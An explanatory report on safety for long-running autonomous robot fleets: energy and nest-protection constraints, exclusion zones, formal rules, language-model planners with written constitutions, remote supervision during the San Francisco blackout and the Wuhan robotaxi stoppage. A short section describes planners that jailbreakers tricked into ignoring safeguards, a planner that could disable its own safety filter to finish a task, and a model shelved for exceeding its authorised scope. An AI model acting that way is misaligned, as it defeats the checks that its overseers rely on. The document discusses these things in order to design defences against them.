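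### Robot ecology and SlothBot

Much of the research that applies this method to long deployments began with a different concern, keeping the robots themselves running. Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist then at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues named the approach in *Robot ecology* (2018). They took from ecology the idea that an animal's behaviour depends closely on its environment. In *Constraint-Based Control Design for Long Duration Autonomy*, Egerstedt says that avoiding breakdowns and not running out of energy matter more for a long-lived robot than doing its task as well as possible.

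Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, took this to its logical end and programmed robots to do nothing except what their constraints require. The software looks for the command that uses the least effort, and even the task is a constraint. They tested it on six small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use over the internet. The robots had to spread out to monitor an area, avoid two other moving robots and keep their batteries charged at six charging stations. The battery constraint was

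**energy left − minimum reserve − energy needed to reach the charger ≥ 0**

The software could relax the monitoring constraint but not the energy and collision constraints, so it relaxed monitoring whenever they conflicted. The laboratory limits the length of each experiment, so the robots used simulated batteries that drained quickly. Each robot went through two charging cycles, and none fell below its energy reserve.

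In a later experiment with real batteries, reported in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019), seven robots monitored an area of 4.5 by 3.5 m and left to recharge at wireless stations when they had to. Their measured battery levels stayed within the set limits. The energy model assumed that the motors always drew their maximum power, so the real batteries drained more slowly than predicted. Keeping within the limits meant that the robots covered the area less well while some of them were charging.

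SlothBot, a slow, solar-powered robot, applied the approach outdoors. It hung from a 100-foot (30 m) cable among the trees of the Atlanta Botanical Garden and measured temperature, carbon dioxide and other conditions. It alternated between monitoring and sleeping, and shut itself down when its battery was low. According to Georgia Tech (2021), it lasted 13 months from May 2020, longer than the few months Egerstedt had hoped for.

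Students took SlothBot down for about an hour every week to check its motors and batteries. In December it shut down and would not restart until a student had removed faulty capacitors and rebuilt its circuits. No software constraint could have prevented this kind of failure. The trial is good evidence that a slow, simple robot can last a year outdoors with regular care, but much weaker evidence that it can last a year without visitors. SlothBot also had few ways to do harm, since it could only move along a cable and take measurements.

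### When the robot's survival conflicts with its surroundings

Egerstedt told the UCI Podcast's *Taking It Easy* (2021) that he did not want SlothBot to become an "invasive species". But the constraints in the laboratory experiments protected only the robots, by keeping their batteries charged and preventing collisions. His evidence that SlothBot fitted into the garden was that squirrels sat on it and that a hawk nesting nearby kept inspecting it at first but eventually seemed to lose interest. Nobody appears to have compared the hawk's breeding success with that of hawks elsewhere.

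If the hawk had nested next to one end of the cable, SlothBot could never have moved more than 30 m from the nest. The 50 m rule would then have required people to remove the robot, even though the hawk apparently ignored it.

A similar problem arises if a bird nests 20 m from a sprayer in sleep mode. The filter is designed for robots approaching nests, not for birds nesting near robots, so it would make the sprayer leave at 3 m/s or more, which would probably frighten the bird more than a motionless machine would. A better rule would be to stay 50 m away or, if a bird settles closer than that, to stay still until a person decides what to do. Engineers can build such rules by combining barrier functions. They use the smaller h to require two conditions at once and the larger h to require at least one of them.

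A robot low on charge can face a harder choice, between passing close to a nest and running out of power. Suppose a sprayer uses 1% of its charge for every 100 m and is 1,000 m from its charger. With a reserve of 5%, it has to turn back when its battery falls to 15%. At 16%, it receives an updated list that shows a new nest beside the track. The detour around the nest adds 800 m, so the robot would need 18% to get home, or 23% with the reserve. Even if it used the whole reserve, it would stop 200 m short of the charger.

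The robot can break the nest rule or run out of power. If it passes 20 m from the nest, it will travel about 92 m inside the protected circle, which takes a minute and a half at 1 m/s. If it runs out of power, someone has to fetch it and might walk past the same nest. For many birds the robot's brief pass may be less harmful, but for a species that easily abandons its eggs it could be worse. An ecologist can judge which option is less harmful before deployment much better than the robot can when it has a sixth of its battery left.

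Designers then have to write the answer into the software as an explicit ranking. They can let the robot violate a constraint with a penalty, as Notomista and Egerstedt did for the monitoring task. If the nest rule and the battery rule conflict and neither can be relaxed, the calculation has no solution, and the robot does whatever a programmer specified for that error. If the programmer chose to repeat the last valid command, the robot will keep driving.

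It is better for a robot to avoid the choice by always keeping a way back, which Egerstedt calls survivability. An operator could apply this idea to the surroundings by requiring each robot to keep enough charge to get home by the longest detour it might need. In the example, the sprayer would turn back at 23% charge instead of 15%. It would do less work on each trip, but it could get home without passing the nest.

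### Fixed and changing exclusion zones

Many rules can be written as a map of areas where robots may not go, without a barrier function. Drone makers call the boundary of such an area a geofence. A warden can read the map, an inspector can compare it with the robots' recorded tracks, and the robots do not have to recognise any animals. This works well for things that stay in place, such as an orchid meadow or a cliff where seabirds nest every year. Engineers can still use a barrier function to make sure the robots slow down before they reach the boundary.

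Whoever controls a robot's software can change or remove the limits on where it goes. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block its drones from entering many restricted areas in the United States. In January 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. The law on where people may fly had not changed, but enforcement now depended on the pilot instead of the drone. An unattended robot has no pilot to heed a warning, so the same update would leave its limits unenforced.

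Zones that protect moving animals need to change as the animals move. A 2008 US rule protects the North Atlantic right whale by limiting most vessels 65 feet or longer to 10 knots in certain areas at certain times of year. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also announces temporary, voluntary slow zones, usually lasting 15 days, around places where people have recently seen right whales or microphones have picked up their calls. Ships can still enter these zones, but a slower ship is less likely to kill a whale if it hits one. An operator of uncrewed ships could automatically convert each new zone into a speed limit, making the voluntary measure binding on its own fleet.

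The age of a sighting matters a great deal. If an animal can move at a certain speed, a zone that is certain to contain it needs a radius of

**required distance + animal's speed × time since the last sighting**

Suppose a flightless bird can walk 200 m an hour and the robots must stay 50 m from it. Three hours after someone last saw it, the zone the robots must avoid has a radius of 650 m and covers 1.3 square kilometres. After a day the radius is almost 5 km, and the zone may be larger than the island. The operator then has to track the birds continuously, for example with radio tags, close their whole habitat for the season, or limit the robots there to a speed slow enough for any bird to get out of the way.

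### Rules written in formal logic

Some permits also specify what has to happen next, and by when. A permit might require a robot that frightens a bird off its nest to leave within five minutes and stay away for a day. A map cannot express this, but a formal language called signal temporal logic can, because it makes statements about measurements over time:

**always (nest occupied → distance ≥ 50 m)**

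**always (bird leaves nest because of robot → within 5 minutes, distance ≥ 200 m for the next 24 hours)**

A computer can check a recorded journey against such formulas and calculate the margin by which the robot kept or broke each rule. If a robot's distances from an occupied nest were 80, 62, 53 and 71 m, it stayed 3 m outside the first rule's 50 m limit. An inspector who saw that margin shrink from month to month could act before any robot broke the rule.

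*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots that turn images and instructions into movement, describes a test called SAFE-SMART. The test converts written safety requirements for driving and navigation into formulas, then checks the paths the vehicles took against these formulas. This exposes failures that a count of completed journeys misses.

Auditing a recorded journey finds a breach only after it has happened, so an operator also needs something that acts on the robot's next command. A precise formula can still be wrong. If the sprayer's boom extends 4 m to each side and the engineers measured from the centre of the robot, the robot can satisfy a 50 m limit with a nozzle 46 m from the nest. A computer also cannot measure whether a robot caused a bird to leave its nest, so someone has to choose a substitute, such as any departure while a robot is within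 100 m.

### Written rules for robots planned by language models

Developers increasingly use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan what robots do. These models can take rules in ordinary English, which seems to avoid the translation problem. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that when roboticists were asked in 2009 about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they objected that nobody could program rules written in English. By 2024, Google DeepMind's AutoRT system was giving a language model a "robot constitution", a list of rules about safety and the limits of the robot's body. Its developers wrote the list by hand, so it covered only the dangers they had thought of.

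Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, generated rules automatically to cover more dangers. They had an image model add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, to photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A language model then wrote good and bad instructions for each scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. To test a constitution, the researchers asked a model whether each instruction violated it and compared the answers with people's judgements. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with handwritten rules or no rules.

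That still leaves disagreement in about one case in six. Short, general constitutions relied more on the model being well-intentioned, while long, detailed ones held up better when the model had been compromised. The researchers do not recommend one constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ from place to place. Ecology differs too, so a rule about malleefowl is of no use on an island without them.

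Models can also understand a rule without applying it correctly to what they see. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier ASIMOV tests. In one part, models received a robot's limits, such as lifting 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Across 164 such cases, the models broke the stated limits between 38.6% and 75% of the time. On written descriptions, the three leading models identified the most likely injury with 92.3% average accuracy.

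The models tested were those of September 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Giving the models more time to reason reduced their errors. But the smaller, faster models that would fit on a robot generally scored lower. Because the robots on the island are often out of contact, they may have to make decisions with a weaker model than the one their developers tested in a data centre.

Newer tests include *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which covers how robots' models understand and respond to risks, and ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced with its Gemini Robotics 2 model in July 2026. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, argues that such a test is necessary but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The ASIMOV tests also mostly concern injuries to people and the limits of the robot's body, so a perfect score would suggest that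 the sprayer is safe around people but reveal little about the risk to the nests.

### Enforcement outside the planner

Written rules are most useful for judgements that no sensor can reduce to a number. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Nobody can write a function h for every danger like that, so the planner itself has to recognize it. But a short program can check the distance to a nest on every command, and it should sit between the planner and the motors so that the planner cannot bypass it.

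A planner that runs on a language model can misread a rule, an update can change how it behaves, and attackers have already tricked the models in commercial robots into ignoring their safeguards. A capable model may also do more than anyone authorised. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A separate filter can block a forbidden movement whatever led the planner to propose it. The filter is also far smaller than a language model, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly.

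*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design of this sort, in which a model reasons about whether an action is safe and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. Two layers can greatly reduce errors if they fail independently. Suppose 40 robots each make 200 movement decisions a day, and 1% of those decisions would take a robot into a protected zone. A filter that misses one in 100 of these violations would reduce them from 80 a day to fewer than one. But if the planner and the filter use the same list of nests, neither will protect a nest that is missing from it.

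The filter also has to be independent of the planner in practice. If the planner can edit the nest list or restart the filter with different settings, it can remove a rule that restricts it, either by mistake or as a step towards finishing its task. The planner should be able to read the list and propose additions, but not delete anything from it. Ideally, the filter would also have its own position sensor, so that one faulty receiver could not give both programs a wrong position.

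Even a filter that works perfectly restricts only what it measures. One that checks distance will not stop a robot from running a noisy pump 59 m from a nest, or 40 robots from queuing at that distance, because each robot obeys the rule. The operator therefore needs fleet-wide constraints, such as no more than two robots within 200 m of a nest at once, as well as an action budget for repeated visits.

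### Old maps, unknown species and changes to the rules

The nest list goes out of date between surveys. If people survey the island every 30 days and a bird can build a nest and lay eggs within 10 days, its eggs may go unprotected for 20 days. During the breeding season, the operator can survey more often or close likely nesting habitat without waiting to find a nest.

A robot that loses contact keeps using the list it already has. The list should therefore expire, like the permission tied to a recent orchid count. After that, the robot should work only where birds are very unlikely to nest, such as on bare rock, or return to its charger.

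Unexpected species are harder to deal with than old maps. Many image-recognition programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels. If an unlisted rare bird arrives, the program may label it as the most similar common one, and the robot will apply the wrong rule without flagging any uncertainty. Engineers can add a label for unknown animals and have the robot keep its distance, take a photograph and send it to a biologist. If this happens 1,000 times a week across 40 robots and each case takes ten minutes, every robot loses about four hours a week. That is probably acceptable, but the biologist has to review 1,000 photographs a week. The extra label also doesn't protect a well-hidden nest that the robot classifies as grass.

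As knowledge improves, people will want to change the rules, and different parts of a rule need different people to approve a looser version.

| Change to the nest rule | Who should approve it |
|---|---|
| Reduce the 50 m limit | The authority that issued the permit |
| Remove a nest from the list | An ecologist who has seen evidence that birds no longer use it |
| Reduce the 8 m margin, or raise γ | Engineers who have tested the sensors and brakes |
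| Let the battery rule override the nest rule | The authority and the operator together |

Small changes in the numbers can have large effects. Cutting the limit from 50 m to 30 m would open 64% of the protected area around each nest to robots. Raising γ would let robots approach nests faster and brake later, without any change to the permit. The authority should therefore see the engineers' settings as well as the 50 m limit, and the operator should record every change, including who made it and why.

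Software can help draft changes to the rules. Sermanet and colleagues found that automatic amendments raised one generated constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. They also argue that people should be able to read and edit such rules. An operator could use the same process to suggest amendments. As with rate limits, however, a person should approve any loosening, following the licence's procedure for software changes.

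Adding protection should be much quicker. Any member of staff who sees a new nest should be able to add it to the list without waiting for a committee. A new zone can cut robots off from their charger, so the software should check that every robot can still reach its charger before the new list takes effect. If some cannot, staff may have to decide whether to bring those robots back past the nest before the rule applies to them, or leave them where they are until someone can collect them.

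## Supervising many robots from a distance

Decisions of that kind take staff time, and one person may be responsible for dozens of robots. How many robots a person can supervise depends on how often they need help, how long it takes to help them, and whether they all need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Neglect time and fan-out

One measure of a robot's autonomy is how long people can leave it alone, according to *Autonomy*, part of an online guide to research on people and robots. Neglect time is how long the robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Together they give the fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can handle:

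**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Suppose a weed-spraying robot works for nine and a half minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. While it works alone, its supervisor has time to help 19 others, so the fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) is 20.

Twenty robots per person is a best case, because it assumes that the robots request help in strict rotation and keep the person busy for every second of the shift. If requests came at random times and varied randomly in length, nearly three robots would be waiting on average, and the average request would wait about a minute and a half.

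The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch attention. Someone who has just helped a robot out of a bog needs a moment to understand the view from another robot on a cliff. If that takes 20 seconds each time, the fan-out drops from 20 to 12.

Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz propose a related measure called fulfilment, the share of a robot's possible courses of action that reach the goal in time without help. They illustrate low fulfilment with a simulated robot that moved in an unintended direction 60% of the time. The best plan the software could find kept the robot away from narrow passages, even though the goal lay beyond them. A cautious robot may likewise stand still when conditions get difficult. If the whole fleet faces the same conditions, every robot's neglect time shrinks at once.

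Staff may also misjudge neglect time, because a sprayer that mistakes orchids for weeds never asks for help.

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person. Assuming each request took 30 seconds, the staff could keep up if the average car requested help no more than once every 21 minutes. Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo usually comes to that limit. All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

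### When requests arrive together

A hypothetical operator has 800 vehicles and ten remote staff who share one queue of requests. Each vehicle makes one 30-second request an hour, so the staff are busy 67% of the time. If requests arrive at random, about one in six has to wait, for nine seconds on average. If each staff member instead handled a separate group of 80 vehicles, two-thirds of requests would have to wait, for about a minute and a half on average. Sharing a queue helps because some vehicles are quiet while others need attention. A shore centre that serves several ships can benefit in the same way.

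The advantage disappears if traffic lights fail across the city and every vehicle requests help four times an hour. The staff then receive 3,200 requests an hour but can answer only 1,200, so the backlog initially grows by 2,000 an hour.

The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a vehicle waiting for an answer doesn't reach new intersections. More than 300 vehicles are stuck after the first 15 minutes. The backlog levels off when about 500 have stopped and the 300 still moving make the 1,200 requests an hour that the staff can answer. Each request then takes 25 minutes, nearly all of it waiting.

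| Staff | Requests per vehicle per hour of driving | Vehicles stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 500 |
| 20 | 4 | 200 |
| 10 | 2 | 200 |
| 20 | 2 | 13 |

Doubling the staff helps as much as halving the requests, but an operator is unlikely to find ten more trained people in 15 minutes. It may be able to reduce requests that quickly by changing which situations trigger them, if engineers have prepared for this beforehand.

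### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing at a dark traffic light. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked during smaller outages. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, and staff fell behind.

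Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and 829 of its cars drove in the affected area before 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for remote help rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began to park the cars or call them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

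During those 11 hours, the cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way, and that ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops.

The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

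Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but its cars still have to return to their depots through the same dark intersections.

SFMTA acknowledges that the city did not design its records to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that it is hard to separate those effects from the blackout's. It also thinks busy staff left many incidents unreported. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

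#### What critics thought had failed

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies driverless car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and did not blame the cars' driving software. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, argued that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require companies to keep backup capacity for large failures.

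In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar affiliated with Stanford, speculates that poor queuing made the delays worse. He writes that companies often have poor systems for assessing, ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not the poor queuing. Smith also noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another. Staff who treat each car as a separate case may answer the one at the back of a jam first, although it can't move until the one at the front does.

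Smith also objects that if a car waits by pausing in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, regulators should arguably class it as a vehicle that still needs a person ready to take over.

The timing supports Koopman's view. Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic light failures and the surge in requests, then took almost another hour to suspend its service. In the invented example, an operator that waited 55 minutes would have had nearly the full backlog of 500 stopped vehicles. The number of failed traffic lights would have been a better warning than the length of the queue.

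#### The software change

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city leaders that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

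This deals with the immediate cause by reducing the requests from every car. But it also removes a human check across the whole fleet, so a flaw in how the software judges dark intersections could become a common-cause failure. The 7,000 crossings are somewhat reassuring, but staff had confirmed some of them, so they are weaker evidence of how the cars would do without confirmation.

The change also applies only to blackouts. An earthquake could raise many different questions at once and bring down the mobile network that carries the answers. SFMTA therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address.

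### Rules on remote staff since the blackout

The California Department of Motor Vehicles updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The rules distinguish remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who advise the vehicle or give it revised goals. Both need training, but only remote drivers need a dedicated permit, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants need a valid driving licence. The licence can be foreign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so Waymo can keep employing staff in the Philippines, where about half of its remote assistants work.

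Since July 2026, someone who can see the vehicle's situation has had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Companies must also report any car that gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver or retrieval, and say whether several of their cars were stuck at once. Companies would not have to report most of the 1,593 stops during the blackout, because the cars eventually drove on without a human driver, so a regulator that relied on these reports alone would miss most of the delay.

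SB 1246, a state law of September 2026, takes effect in July 2028. It requires companies to have enough "communications capacity" for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). If a failure affects the whole fleet, companies must immediately tell local authorities where the vehicles are and send technicians to any that staff can't recover remotely. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports that companies may be fined if a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes.

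An earlier draft of the law would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For 3,000 cars, that would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The official summary of the final law includes no ratio. Inspectors could easily check a ratio, but it would require the same staffing for cars that request help once a week as for cars that request it every ten minutes. A capacity requirement suits the problem better if it covers people as well as data links and if "maximum" means a day like 20 December. A regulator could test this by having a company replay that day's requests, scaled up to its current fleet, and measuring how long the cars wait.

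Senator Markey's investigation paid more attention to signal delay. Waymo reported an average delay of 150 milliseconds between its cars and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff overseas. The difference hardly matters when a stationary car needs advice, especially if it has spent ten minutes in a queue. It matters more for remote driving, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels just over a metre in 250 milliseconds.

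### Deciding which robots get attention

When there are more requests than staff can answer, answering them in order of arrival is simple but often wasteful. If harm grows steadily while a robot waits, a standard rule from queuing theory ranks each request by

**priority = harm per minute of waiting / minutes needed to help**

Suppose a car is blocking a fire station, which causes 60 units of harm a minute, and moving it will take five minutes. Its priority is 60 divided by 5, or 12. A car alone at a quiet intersection causes two units a minute and needs half a minute of help, so its priority is 4. But if that car is at the front of a jam of ten stuck cars, helping it frees all ten, so its priority rises to 40. Staff should then help it first, because this delays the fire engine by only 30 seconds.

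Some harm comes all at once, so staff also need to know how much time is left before it happens. If one sprayer's battery will fail in six minutes, the tide will reach another in 12, and each needs five minutes of help, staff can save both only by starting with the battery. Taking the earliest deadline first works well when staff can meet every deadline. When they can't, it can waste their time on robots they can no longer save.

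Calls from emergency services should not have to compete with the robots for staff attention. In the hypothetical blackout, keeping two of the ten staff free for the phones would leave about 560 vehicles stopped instead of 500. That is a real drawback, but dispatchers could get an answer about the vehicles that mattered most.

#### Learning from each intervention

Staff can also reduce future requests for help if the robots learn from the help they get. Ryan Hoque and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Fleet-DAgger*, calling it interactive fleet learning. Their software decided which robots should get a person's attention and used the person's corrections to train the program that all the robots shared. They measured "return on human effort", which is how much the fleet achieved relative to the human work it used. In tests with 100 simulated robots, their best method achieved up to 8.8 times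 the return of the methods they compared it with. They also tried the approach on four real robot arms with two remote supervisors.

Sirius-Fleet, which Huihan Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, tries to alert a person before something goes wrong. It predicts the results of a robot's next actions and sends an alert if those results look abnormal. As the robots improve, it adjusts its criteria and sends fewer alerts.

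Both methods reduce the average workload, but the staff needed in a blackout depends on the peak workload. If an operator cuts staff as requests become rarer, it may have fewer people available in an emergency than it had when the robots were less capable. The remaining staff will also have had less practice.

#### Sampling past actions

Ranking and learning both depend on some sign of trouble, so they can miss errors that a robot makes with high confidence. Staff can look for these errors by checking a random sample of the robots' completed work. The more work they check, the more likely they are to find at least one error.

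In the invented orchid case, the robots sprayed 6,000 plants a day, 2% of them orchids, and nobody noticed for 30 days. If staff had checked 150 random photographs a day, they would have had a 95% chance of finding an orchid on the first day. At ten seconds a photograph, this takes 25 minutes. A reviewer who recognised only half of the orchids would need to check 300 photographs for the same chance. The operator can measure what share of orchids a reviewer recognises by adding photographs of known orchids to the sample.

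A random sample is much worse at finding one faulty robot. If only one of the 40 robots made the error, 150 photographs would give about a 7% chance of finding it each day. Staff should therefore check extra photographs from robots that have just had a repair or an update, and from any work near rare species. The rest of the sample should stay random, because nobody can list all the places where a robot might go wrong.

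### Approval, intervention and review

People can approve an act beforehand, intervene while it is happening, or review it afterwards, as they do when they check a sample. *Autonomy* includes a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that distinguishes these arrangements. At level 5, the machine acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and then reports. Other researchers have pointed out that such a scale works better when applied to each part of a job than to the whole job. A sprayer might drive by itself, spray common weeds and report afterwards, and wait for approval before spraying near orchids.

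| | Approval before | Intervention during | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can it prevent the first mistake?** | Yes, if the person notices it | Only if the person is quick enough | No |
| **Staff time for 6,000 plants a day** | About 17 hours, at ten seconds each | Constant watching | 25 minutes, for 150 photographs |
| **If contact is slow** | Works if the robot can wait safely | Fails for any act that finishes before the order arrives | Works, but more mistakes accumulate |
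| **If contact is intermittent** | Works for batches of planned acts | Fails during the gaps | Works if the robot keeps records and has an action budget |

Waymo's confirmation checks were a form of approval. They protected the cars from a wrong decision at a dark traffic light, but they relied on the car being able to wait safely for an answer. By contrast, Aurora (2026) told Senator Markey that its driverless trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if remote staff do not respond.

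A person's approval can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, though the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Reviewers should therefore check the staff's answers as well as the robots' actions. Aurora records every remote session and reviews the recordings.

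Intervention is the most sensitive to delay. It can prevent harm only if

**time for the report to arrive + time to decide + time for the order to arrive < time until the harm is done**

Suppose each message takes two seconds and a person needs ten seconds to decide. The person can stop a robot that is a minute's drive from a nest, but not a spray that takes three seconds. A veto, as at level 6, is also less reliable on a poor connection, because silence may mean that the person agrees or that the request never arrived, so the robot should wait for an explicit yes.

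Long delays in approval are acceptable if the robots send their requests early enough. They could photograph the plants they plan to spray on Monday, send the pictures whenever they have a connection, and return on Wednesday to spray the ones that staff approved. This requires a second trip. A bird may also have nested beside a plant in the meantime, so the robots still have to check their surroundings, and approvals should expire after a few days.

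If the island's connection fails for a week, the robots can keep spraying common weeds until they use up their action budget, and staff can review the stored photographs later. But if the robots can't confidently identify a plant near the orchids, they have to leave it alone until someone can look at it.

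## Losing contact, stopping and retiring a fleet

A robot that has received no signal from its operator for a week can't determine whether its antenna has broken or the company has gone bankrupt, so engineers have to decide beforehand what it will do. The robot detects that it has lost contact, waits in case the link comes back, and then enters its fallback state. After that it either returns to work or reaches the end of its service.

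### Detecting the loss and waiting

A common way to detect a lost link is a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's server sends at regular intervals. The robot assumes it has lost contact once it misses several in a row. Suppose the server sends each of the 40 weed-spraying robots on the hypothetical island one message a minute, and each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If two misses in a row count as lost contact, the fleet will have nearly six false alarms a day. If the limit is three, it will have about 21 a year. But real misses cluster, because a robot that drives behind a hill receives nothing until it comes out again, so the limit has to be longer than the longest ordinary gap.

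When a robot goes silent, the operator cannot tell whether it has stopped or is spraying as usual with a broken transmitter. It is safer to assume it is still spraying and to subtract its full daily allowance from the fleet's action budget until somebody finds out.

How long the robot should keep working without contact depends on how soon it could do harm. A car in traffic may have only seconds. A sprayer can restrict its work in stages. It might stop working near orchids after ten minutes without contact, then stop spraying altogether and return to its charger after three days.

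### When stopping is dangerous

Whether a machine can safely stop depends on where it is and what is moving around it.

| Machine | If it simply stops | A better fallback | What the better fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeding robot | Usually nothing happens, unless the tide is coming in or the nozzle has stuck open | Shut the nozzle, drive to dry ground and stop | A valve that closes without power |
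| Car in a traffic lane | Drivers behind it have to brake or swerve, and passengers may be trapped | Leave the road, then stop | Sensors, maps and driving software on board |
| Ship under way | It drifts with the wind and current | Hold its position in open water, or anchor | Power, sea room and warning lights |
| Satellite | It can't stop, and without manoeuvres it avoids nothing | Keep avoiding collisions, then lower its orbit | Fuel, power and recent tracking data |

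Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use one lane of a ring road, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a car stopped in that lane. A car that stops there for two hours has a 21% chance of being hit. If it instead drives slowly to an exit for two minutes, 40 vehicles come up behind it and the chance is about 0.4%, even if each is as likely to hit a slow car as a stopped one.

The car can crawl to the exit only if it can still drive. If its cameras have failed, stopping in the lane may be the least bad choice left. Engineers therefore need a ranked list of fallbacks and a way for the car to detect which ones it can still carry out.

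Ships often have more time. An uncrewed survey vessel drifting at 1.5 knots towards a reef six nautical miles away will take four hours to reach it, which may be long enough to restart an engine or send a tug. In a harbour, they may have almost none. The container ship *Dali* had a full crew when it lost power in Baltimore in March 2024. About four minutes later it hit a bridge, and the collapse killed six road workers.

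### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan in early 2026. On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 of them stopped in the middle of the road, according to a Reuters report relayed in Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. A contributor's column on 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100 and says the cars stood on main roads, including the city's second and third ring roads. On either count, most of the Wuhan fleet did not stall in traffic, and nobody has publicly explained why only some cars did.

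Some passengers reached help much faster than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one who saw an on-screen message asking them to stay belted in and promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes, nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and then called the company more than 20 times before anyone answered. The column describes a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came. The cars' doors did open, but some people were afraid to step out into fast traffic.

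Accounts conflict on whether there were collisions. The column reports several rear-end collisions, and 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, also mentions collisions. ECO's *China retoma licenças para ‘robotáxis’ após incidente com centena de carros* (2026) reports no accidents or injuries. The police announced that nobody was hurt, which would be consistent with minor collisions.

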